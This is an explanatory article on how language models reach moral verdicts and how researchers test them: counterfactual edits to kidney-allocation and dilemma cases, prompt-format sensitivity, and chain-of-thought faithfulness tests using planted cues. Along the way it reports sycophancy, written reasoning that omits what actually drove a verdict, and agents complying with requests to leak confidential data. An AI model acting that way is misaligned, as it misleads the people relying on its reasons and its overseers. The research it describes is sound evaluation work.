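# How large language models reach ethical decisions, and how to keep evaluating them in use

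## What it means to ask why a model made a moral choice

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them questions with moral stakes, from workplace quarrels to end-of-life care, and clinics have begun to use them in diagnosis and treatment planning. Since about 2020, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have tested how the models answer moral questions and tried to work out what produces those answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 such evaluations and found that their number was doubling about every 14 months.

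Suppose two patients are eligible for one donor kidney. Patient A is 32, has two alcoholic drinks a day and has no dependants. Patient B is 55, does not drink and supports two family members. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on pairs of invented patients much like these. A model asked to choose picks Patient A and explains that a younger recipient stands to gain more years of life from the transplant. The explanation is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the patients' ages affected the choice.

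### How a model produces an answer

The program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so by the end of the question the numbers can carry information about ages and drinking habits that appeared several lines earlier. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The program then uses the final layer's activations to compute a score for every token it could write next.

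The program converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *T* is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. If only "A" and "B" are serious candidates at the point of decision, and A's score is higher by 2, the model picks A about 88 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, about 98 times in 100 at 0.5, and almost every time as the temperature approaches zero.

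A model can give different answers to the same question, so one answer is only a sample of what it might say. Dickerson and colleagues left every model at a temperature of 1 and ran a set of 14 kidney cases 60 times. Each model usually repeated its choice in a given case. The less common choice made up between 0.24% of answers (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku), compared with 17.31% among human participants.

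The scores come from training. In pretraining, an automatic procedure works through an enormous collection of books, websites and academic writing, adjusting the model's internal settings to make each actual next word slightly more probable. Nobody enters a rule about kidneys, but the collection includes a great deal of human writing about fairness, responsibility and harm. According to IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, the models learn how people typically talk about ethical questions. Some of the scholars interviewed there conclude that the result cannot be moral reasoning, but next-word prediction alone does not settle that, because it describes the form of the output and not the calculation that produces it.

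Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate alternative answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A known side effect is sycophancy, which *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes as a tendency to appeal to human evaluators over telling the truth. If a user hints at a preference for Patient B, the model may choose Patient B for that reason alone.

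Another AI model can also rate the answers, using principles written by the developer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes such principles in a text it calls a constitution. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning differing moral views and live disagreements into a portable principle, a score or an ordered list. This kind of training needs such a step because it can only use ranked answers. As a result, a developer may have settled part of the kidney question, such as how far benefit should outweigh equal treatment, long before the model is given any patient's case.

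### Verdict, stated reason and cause

The answer about the kidney contains a verdict (the option or judgement the model gives) and a stated reason, but it does not show what caused the model to give that answer.

To find the cause of a verdict, researchers look for driving factors, which are features of the case, the wording or the model that would change the verdict if they were different. If someone lists the 55-year-old first, changes nothing else, and the model now picks the 55-year-old, then list position was a driving factor, even though the explanation cited years of life. If both patients are 55 and the model still picks the drinker without dependants, now citing some other consideration, then the age difference was not necessary for the verdict, and the original reason was at best a partial explanation. But if raising Patient A's age to 70 reverses the choice, and shuffling the irrelevant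 details does not, then the explanation was a fair account of what mattered. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

If a hospital asks why a model chose one transplant candidate over another, "age" is an answer about the case. Someone could also point to the pattern of activations that carries age through the layers, or to the many pretraining documents that favour younger recipients. All of these explanations can be true of the same choice. The hospital mostly needs to know which features of the case drove the choice, while a developer who wants to change the behaviour needs to know something about the network or the training data.

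It also matters whether the reason comes before or after the verdict. Because a model writes one token at a time, an explanation that follows "Patient A" cannot have influenced that choice. Reasoning that the model writes first, its chain of thought, becomes part of the text from which it computes the verdict, so it can influence the verdict, but it may not. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by MINT Research, reports that Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone diverts it towards others. The reasoning written before the verdict appealed more to duties than the explanations written afterwards, which leaned towards consequences. Someone who read only the explanations would therefore get a different impression of what had influenced the verdicts.

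Fluency does little to help readers tell a faithful reason from an unfaithful one. In the experiments of *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a human or a model had written each. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75%. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral scenarios they favoured the machine's. They also agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whether or not it had. A reader's approval of a justification is no evidence of which features of the case produced the verdict.

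Researchers have mostly studied verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, with searches ending in July 2025. Of these, 68 evaluated the models' verdicts, 33 also asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the justifications were the actual basis for the verdicts. Methods for such tests already existed in other parts of AI research, so the omission was due more to a lack of connection between the two literatures than to a technical barrier.

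### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* centered on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, either of which a good test score might reflect. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. When judging a deception, for example, a competent system would take into account that it was part of planning a surprise party, but not that it happened on a Tuesday. Competence in this sense depends on which features affect the system's answers, and researchers can test that experimentally without taking a position on whether the model is conscious.

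A hospital cannot test a model on every case it will ever meet, so good performance on a test is not enough. Suppose a model is tested on 500 pairs of patients and always picks the patient most people would pick, but does so because the people who wrote the test described that patient at slightly greater length. Its score is perfect, but in real files the length of a description depends on who was on shift, so the model's verdicts go wrong in a way the test did not reveal. The performance of a model that based its verdicts on age, health and need would have carried over to the real files. This is why Haas and colleagues write that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

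Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting what people will say about a moral case is a different task from reasoning about it. They compare this to mathematics. Nobody would call a system good at mathematics just because it perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions, since it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

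Their experiments suggest that the difference shows up in practice. They first gave six models 12 short moral scenarios from published datasets and had 590 people compare the models' answers, in pairs, with each other and with the best of several human answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five questions, including how well an answer spotted the morally important features and noticed missing information. They then wrote new scenarios that hid the important features among irrelevant detail, and several models fell significantly below the humans at spotting them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated score on that question fell from 0.14 above the human level to 0.35 below it, roughly equivalent to going from winning 53% of comparisons with a human answer to winning 41%.

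The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. Researchers disagree about whether current systems have competence. May does not believe that they do, though he thinks future systems might. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral philosopher writes that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, question the broadly pessimistic conclusions of recent evaluations. The Cosmos Institute essay recommends giving a capable model a hard problem and reading its answer. The answer may reasonably impress a reader, but it only shows performance, and the disagreement is about whether competence produced it.

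### Labels from ethics and psychology

Many studies sort verdicts and reasons using labels from moral philosophy. Under duty-based (deontological) theories, of which Immanuel Kant's is the best known, some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. Someone reasoning this way about the kidney might say that both patients have an equal claim and that a lottery is the only fair procedure. Under outcome-based (consequentialist) theories, whether an act is right depends on its effects. A utilitarian following Jeremy Bentham, who would add up everyone's well-being, would count both Patient A's extra years and the loss to Patient B's family. Under character-based theories (virtue ethics), which go back to Aristotle, the right act is what a fair, honest and compassionate person would do.

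Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas by Benedict Brady, uses the duty and outcome labels. Three AI models grade each response by majority vote. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that, of the leading models compared, Anthropic's recent Claude models were the most duty-based and xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most outcome-based. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) tests whether models can reason under five ethical theories when told to. It finds that they favor Bentham's and Kant's, possibly as a side effect of how developers train them.

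A label of this kind describes the text a model produced, without showing that the model used the theory to reach its answer. Choosing "Patient A" is an outcome-based verdict if the reason is that Patient A would gain more years of life, but a model that always picked the first name on the list would get the same label.

Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory that describes the concerns people draw on, in varying proportions, when they make moral judgements: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in the six-part version, liberty. It makes no claim about what is right. Psychologists measure these concerns with questionnaires and short vignettes, which researchers can give to a language model almost unchanged. The model's score shows which people's answers resemble its own. The theory is the most common framework in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, with nine papers,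 probably in part because its tests are so easy to reuse.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Reasonable people disagree about the kidney case, and Snoswell and colleagues argue that the same is true of most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Even so, 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed score models against a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online participants or a panel of experts. Those scores measure agreement with a chosen group of people rather than accuracy.

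Agreement with a group can mean matching its majority choice or matching its whole spread of answers. If 70 people in 100 choose Patient A, a model that chooses A every time agrees with the majority but misrepresents the 30 who disagreed. Dickerson and colleagues therefore compare both. Majority preferences can also conflict with one another. If a third of a group ranks three patients A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities.

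The main alternative, used in 28 of the surveyed papers, is to measure consistency, meaning whether a model treats similar cases alike or repeats its answer when asked again. This requires no right answer, but it is a weak test, since a model that always favoured the heavier drinker would pass. Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them adequately, it is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are understandable. Somebody still has to decide what range is acceptable, and Haas and colleagues expect it to differ enough between cultures and fields that evaluations would have to differ too.

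### Where models enter decisions

How much the cause of a verdict matters depends partly on who sees the verdict before it takes effect. When a model only gives advice, as with the healthcare chatbots that Snoswell and colleagues mention, which advise on treatment, a person can weigh the advice or ignore it. The model's stated reason has the most effect in this setting because the person weighs it, and a reason that doesn't reflect why the model gave the advice misleads them even when the advice is good.

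Models also work as filters. In content moderation, a model's verdict can decide which posts stay up and which ones a human moderator sees. With so many posts, few people will read a reason for each decision, so a factor unrelated to the rules can drive the model's verdicts for a long time before anyone notices a pattern.

Agents carry out tasks themselves, using email, files or other software. Philosophy Bench simulates this position. In one scenario, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of the requests that would have broken a duty-based principle, and Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. If an agent complies with a request like the vice-president's, the data has left the company before anyone reads the agent's explanation.

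## Experiments that change the case or its wording

Researchers test whether a patient's age affects a model's verdict by changing only the age and asking again. The model's answers also vary between runs of the same prompt, so researchers repeat the original question to measure the noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when the prompt doesn't. The flip rate is the share of cases in which a change to the prompt changes the verdict. It is evidence of an effect only if it is higher than the noise floor.

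Anyone who can send questions to a model can run such a test. The hard part is leaving everything else alone.

### A worked example

In one pair that Dickerson and colleagues used, both patients are 55 and have two drinks a day, but Patient A has no dependants and Patient B has two. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose Patient A in 39 of 60 runs (65%), 15 percentage points above an even split. Because Patient A also came first in every prompt, this gap could reflect either a preference for the patient without dependants or a tendency to pick the first patient listed.

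Reversing the order separates the two explanations. Suppose that in another 60 runs, with the patient without dependants now in second place, the model picks that patient 33 times, or 55% (an invented figure). Call the two shares *p*₁ = 0.65 and *p*₂ = 0.55. Then:

- effect of having no dependants = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 − 0.5 = 0.10
- effect of being listed first = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2 = 0.05

So the dependants accounted for 10 of the 15 points and the order for the other 5. If the second share had been 35%, the order would have accounted for all 15. With 60 runs in each order, the 10-point estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 19 points. More runs would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to this pair. Estimating the effect of dependants in general requires many pairs, with patients of different ages and habits.

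Dickerson and colleagues reversed the order of the patients as a check. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 cases (36%), all of them among the seven in which the patients had different numbers of dependants. GPT-4o's preference changed in one case and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. Order never changed a model's preference when the patients differed only in age or drinking. The paper describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as preferring patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people. But in all three cases in which the patients differed only in dependants, the patient with fewer came first in the original order, so some of that preference was probably a preference for whichever patient was listed first.

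### How much each attribute counts

Changing one attribute shows which way it shifts the verdict. To measure how much it matters relative to other attributes, researchers have to make the attributes conflict. Dickerson and colleagues built eight patient profiles from three attributes with two values each: age 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problem or a skin cancer in remission. Eight profiles make 28 possible pairs. An earlier study had presented all 28 to 289 people, and the new study presented them to each model 30 times. A profile's win rate is the share of its pairings that it wins.

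Since every combination of values appears, the win rates give a rough weight for each attribute. Take the average win rate of the four profiles with the preferred value and subtract the average of the other four. An attribute that always decided the contest would score 57 points. The win rates in the paper's appendix give these results:

| Model | Age | Drinking | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 45 | 26 |
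| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 52 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 30 | 18 |

The human participants gave age more weight than drinking, while three of these four models gave drinking more weight than age. DeepSeek-R1 also put age first, but much more rigidly than people did. People sometimes chose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas DeepSeek-R1 consistently favoured the younger patient. Llama 3.3 70B was just as rigid about drinking.

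The weights in the table depended partly on the conversation, so they don't purely describe each model's values. In the main experiment, a model could see the earlier pairs and its own answers to them. When the researchers put each pair in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to putting age first, regardless of how much each patient drank. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro instead chose whichever patient the prompt called "Patient A" when the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health.

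A third set of cases compared easy choices with contested ones. When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose differently from the human majority. They gave more weight to the years of life a patient stood to gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting and to obesity. Agreement with people on easy cases is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle hard ones.

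### Coin flips and fine-tuning

A forced choice hides indecision, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people. The researchers also tried four other wordings, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", in case the models had treated "flip a coin" as an unserious answer, but indecision remained rare.

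They then fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. The models then had to predict ten further decisions by each of the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% when the choice was between two patients, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. Training also changed the models' preferences, so that they chose the lighter drinker more often and the patient with fewer dependants less often, as people did.

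A few thousand examples are enough to change which attributes drive a model's verdicts. It is less clear how much the models learned about human judgement, since a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients' attributes, reached 78% and 64% on the same test. The models were worse at predicting when a person would flip a coin. Before fine-tuning, none of the four models had flipped a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. They had learned roughly how often people are undecided, but not which cases leave them undecided. Part of that failure was unavoidable, since the prompt didn't tell the model whose decision it was predicting.

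Examples in the prompt worked less well than training. The researchers showed larger models 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82% right, so the examples contained enough information for more accurate predictions.

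### Good looks and other personal traits

The same method can show whether a decision depends on traits that plainly shouldn't affect it, unlike age and health, which arguably matter to who should get a kidney. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Yan, Zhu and Xu, 2025) tested nine models on 20 descriptions in seven categories: age, gender, clothing, colour, race, looks and disability. Many of these are protected attributes, meaning traits that anti-discrimination law covers.

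The models faced four dilemmas. In two, they had to choose whom to help, by giving one of several stranded travellers a lift on a snowy night or by taking one swimmer into a small boat. In the other two, they had to choose whom to harm, by throwing one person out of a sinking hot-air balloon or by steering a car with failed brakes into one of three people. The seven categories appeared alone and in all 21 possible pairs, such as age with gender. Each model answered each of these 28 set-ups 50 times in every dilemma, for 5,600 answers per model and 50,400 in total.

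The main measure is normalised frequency, the number of times a model picked a description divided by the number of times it picked anything in that category. If a model answers ten questions about gender, names one of the people in eight answers and picks "masculine" in four of those, the normalised frequency of "masculine" is 4/8, or 0.5. This measure excludes the two answers that named nobody, which the paper counts separately as sensitivity (here 2/10, or 0.2). Answers that named nobody were more common in the dilemmas about harm, so the preferences measured there are based on fewer choices.

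All nine models showed preferences. Overall, they favoured people described as good-looking, modestly dressed, black or disabled, and disfavoured people described as unpleasant-looking, luxuriously dressed, yellow or non-disabled. The five open models leaned more towards "African", "disabled", "black" and "androgynous" than the four closed ones. The preference for good-looking people was much stronger when the descriptions combined two traits than when looks were the only difference. Yan and colleagues suggest that models can conceal their tendencies more easily in simple choices than in complex ones. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that answers simply vary with the format of the question.

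Not all of these preferences are unfair. A disabled swimmer may be in more danger than the others, and a disabled traveller may find it harder to wait in the snow. Good looks are unrelated to need, so the preference based on them is the clearest sign of bias in the study.

Even so, the order of the options could explain some of these preferences. The paper doesn't mention shuffling the people, and its list of attributes puts "good-looking", "modest" and "black" first in their categories and "unpleasant-looking", "luxury" and "yellow" last. If the prompts followed that list, the three favoured descriptions also came first. In the car dilemma the models mostly chose to hit the eight-year-old and the modestly dressed person, who are again first on their lists. Order can't explain everything, because "disabled" comes second of two, and in the balloon the models mostly threw out the 70-year-old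 and the luxuriously dressed person, who come last. Reversing the lists would have been easy, and the kidney experiment shows why it was worth doing.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single wording for each dilemma, tested only in English and did not compare the models with people. Their prompts also asked for one person's name or description and offered no way to declare a tie. The study is good evidence that personal descriptions can influence forced choices, but weaker evidence of how strong that influence would be with another wording or if the model had other facts to consider.

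### The same quarrel told differently

A change of wording must leave the facts the same, which is harder in a long story than in a two-line description of a patient. In the largest attempt, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each post. Four other models then judged whether the fault lay with the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or whether more information was needed. These models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts, and each also judged every original three times.

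The edits were of three kinds. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a line meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". A flip is a verdict on an edited story that differs from the majority of the model's three verdicts on the original.

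| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, since 7.5% lies within the 4–13% range of the models' disagreement with themselves. The comparison is too generous to the models. The noise floor counts a case if any of the three verdicts on the original disagreed, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with a majority. Suppose a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Three repeats will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a single new verdict will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. For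 a model that alternates between two verdicts, the comparable noise floor is between a third and two-thirds of the published one, or about 3% to 6% for the four models together. GPT-4.1's surface flip rate is nearly double even its published floor. Trivial edits therefore probably do change a few verdicts in every hundred, though not many.

The 24.3% for point of view is far above the floor however the floor is calculated, but it also reflects other changes. The original posts were already in the first person, yet rewriting them in the first person without the forum's jargon changed 21.3% of verdicts. Moving to the third person changed 27.3%, so the change of narrator may account for only about six points. The models may also have been responding to differences in the instructions and the names for the verdicts. One passage of the paper describes the instructions as identical, but the templates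 in its appendix give the rewritten stories different instructions and different verdict names.

Across all the posts, persuasion edits that inserted lines of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the writer by 1.9 points, which simple sycophancy would not predict. Lines reporting that other people blamed the writer raised it by 4.3 points. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models changed their verdict and blamed him.

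A model's answers to the unaltered post give some warning of which verdicts will flip. For a random 200 posts, the researchers collected 15 verdicts from each model and calculated the normalised entropy:

NE = −(1/log *K*) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five) and *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*. Entropy is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. Fourteen matching verdicts and one different one give about 0.15, close to DeepSeek V3's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip was 15–25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35–55%. The researchers calculated entropy from 14 of the runs and flips from the other, so that one odd verdict would not affect both measures.

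The flip rate also depended on the original verdict. Verdicts blaming the other party flipped only 8.9% of the time. The paper gives two different flip rates for "no one at fault", 30.2% and 54.0%, but both are much higher. Of all flips, 58% changed whether the model blamed the writer at all. Someone who asks about a quarrel with no clear culprit is therefore the most likely to get an answer that depends on how they told the story.

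### Changing the question instead of the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the story alone and changed how they asked for the verdict. The standard format asked for the verdict and then an explanation. A second format asked for the explanation first. A third moved the instructions into the system message, the text that a developer gives a model separately from what the user writes. All three offered the same five verdicts. In a sample of 1,200 stories, agreement between these structured formats was only 67.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55.

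On the 100 unaltered posts in the sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-4.1 was nonetheless the most consistent of the four models when the question stayed the same, so consistency on an unchanged question doesn't guarantee stability when the prompt changes.

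The paper ranks question format as the largest source of flips, ahead of any change to the story. That ranking depends partly on the sample. The researchers chose 300 stories for each of four verdicts so that all four were equally represented. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The sample therefore has a much larger share of fragile cases than the set used for the 7.5% and 24.3%, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, even Claude's 11% is a lot for a change that adds nothing to the facts.

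In a fourth format, the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted their free-form replies into the five categories. On the unaltered posts, 55% of the verdicts differed from those in the standard format. The share of replies blaming the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies contained no verdict. Some of this difference comes from the sorting, since GPT-4.1-mini agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of the replies, while the raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. It agreed with them well on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the writer, so the fall in blame is more trustworthy than the 55% figure. That fall matters for anyone who relies on benchmark scores, because a user who describes a quarrel to a chatbot rarely supplies a list of verdicts to choose from.

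Longer reasoning before the answer made verdicts only slightly more consistent across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8% of the time, and 69.2% with extended thinking on. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### Leaning towards "no" and towards inaction

Yes-or-no questions bring two further risks. A model may lean towards the word "no" whatever the question. It may also lean towards inaction, judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. If a model answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", the cause could be either tendency or a considered view that reporting would be wrong.

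Asking the question both ways helps to separate a lean towards the word "no" from a lean towards inaction. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Should I report my colleague?" 30% of the time and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?" 50% of the time (both invented figures). Without a lean towards either word, the two shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 80%, so the lean towards "no" lowers each share by 10 points. Correcting for it puts support for reporting at 40% and for keeping quiet at 60%. Testing whether the remaining preference for keeping quiet is a lean towards inaction requires another case, in which the model's user must act to keep quiet, such as by deleting a report that will otherwise go out automatically. Asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning would show at which stage of training a lean appeared.

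The kidney choices and the four dilemmas about personal traits can't reveal a lean towards inaction, because every option they list is an action.

Reversed questions can also make a model look less consistent than it is. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether three small open models keep to one ethical outlook when the wording changes. For each of four situations, they wrote questions for duty-based, outcome-based and character-based ethics, with three versions of each question, which gave 108 answers across the three models. They translated the answers into formal logic, with help from another model, and checked each pair for contradictions. The main result they report is a contradiction rate of up to 78%.

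That figure, seven contradictions in nine pairs, is for a single situation under duty-based ethics, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. The averages for the three outlooks were between 14% and 25%. In the dementia case, one version asks whether the lie is morally correct and another asks whether telling the truth is, so a consistent model should answer them differently. Nokhiz and colleagues also collected only one answer to each prompt, so there is no measure of how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. The study shows that small models can give answers that are hard to reconcile, but not how often a change of wording is the reason.

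### When a changed verdict is reasonable

It is fair to count a flip above the noise floor as a mistake when the edit changes only the weather or the order of two patients, but often not when it changes the narrator. Someone describing their own quarrel has a motive to leave things out, and a sensible listener allows for that, whereas a neutral third-person account of the same events seems to come from someone without a stake in them. "I feel like I messed up here" may also be a sign of remorse, and a remark that the other person has done this before is relevant if true. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat their persuasion edits as possible evidence, and they accept that even a rewrite meant to preserve the content can change how intentional an action seems.

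Their own check of the rewriting supports the caution. Two reviewers read 100 altered stories and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict, but one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

Among the point-of-view flips, 1,852 moved towards blaming the writer and 1,254 moved away from it. The models may be more lenient towards a person speaking for themselves than towards a stranger in a story. But random flips would also have gone mostly towards blame, because well over half of the original verdicts cleared the writer. A better test, which the study did not include, would ask people to judge both versions of each story. If their verdicts changed as often as the models' and in the same cases, the models would be responding to something that people also consider relevant.

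This defence is harder to make when only the question format changes. Moving the instructions into or out of the system message doesn't change any fact about a quarrel. Asking for an explanation first might improve the verdict by prompting more thought. If so, many benchmarks record the worse verdict, because they record the one given without an explanation first.

### What the verdicts leave open

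These experiments can show that a feature changed the verdict, but not what happened inside the model in between. For example, two different procedures would produce DeepSeek-R1's near-total preference for younger patients. The model could choose the younger patient and consider drinking and health only if the ages are equal, or it could add up points for all three attributes and give age more points than the other two together. With these eight profiles, both procedures can give the same verdict in all 28 pairs. Their verdicts would differ if someone added a fourth attribute or ages that were only a year apart, so a hospital would want to know beforehand which procedure its model used.

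These experiments also miss the effects of features that nobody varies. Three attributes with two values each make eight profiles and 28 pairs, few enough to test completely. Ten such attributes make 1,024 profiles and 523,776 pairs, and a real patient's file contains far more than ten facts. Researchers therefore have to choose what to change, and they mostly choose what they already suspect. The model's explanation may not help them choose, since it can omit a factor that drove the verdict. Replaying real cases with one attribute changed brings in details that an invented case would lack, but someone still has to pick the attribute. Dickerson and colleagues had to think of starting a new conversation for each pair before they could discover that the label "Patient A" could decide who got the kidney.

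## What models' written reasoning reveals about their choices

Evaluators might not have to guess which attributes to vary if they can read the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer, but only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached the answer. For example, if DeepSeek-R1 writes that it compared the two ages and considered drinking only to break a tie, a hospital could learn the procedure from that explanation. Researchers have therefore built tests of faithfulness.

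### A step in the calculation or an account of it

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can perform for a single token. The model can exceed this limit by writing an intermediate result into the text and starting the next step from there. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. The chain of thought is therefore part of the computation on tasks hard enough to need such a series.

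A model can choose between two patients described by three attributes without writing out a series of reasoning steps. Its activations may already favour Patient A by the end of the question, in which case the reasoning is written to fit a choice the model has already made.

The same model can do both. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot reports a test in which eleven models received hints about the answer to a question. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint required a calculation, they wrote it out. Most moral dilemmas that researchers use are more like the simple hints, since they consist of a few facts and a forced choice.

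### Planting a cue

The best-known test adds a cue that might sway the model and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In an invented example, a model chooses Patient A in 60 of 100 pairs. The researcher asks again, adding a line that says a senior surgeon leans towards Patient B, and the model switches to Patient B in 30 of those 60 pairs. The researcher reads the reasoning for only these 30, because the line didn't change the choice in the others. If six of them mention the surgeon, the score is 6/30, or 20%. With a noise floor of 5%, about three of the 60 choices would have switched without the surgeon, so a fairer score is 6/27, or 22%.

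Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted features that biased models towards an answer, such as worked examples in which the right option always came first. The models gave fluent explanations that didn't mention the planted feature. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic followed up with reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how the role of written reasoning changes with the difficulty of the task, the models in Chen and colleagues' study acknowledged a hint in under 20% of the cases where they relied on one.

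A low score shows that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the verdict. A high score is weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because the score covers only the planted lines. A model that mentions all of them may still leave out another influence, such as a preference for lighter drinkers.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes whether reasoning mentions a planted hint from the broader question of whether it is faithful when the prompt hasn't been tampered with. It cites one study that found reasoning was often unfaithful in natural settings too, and another that found faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model, so a single score for a model doesn't mean much.

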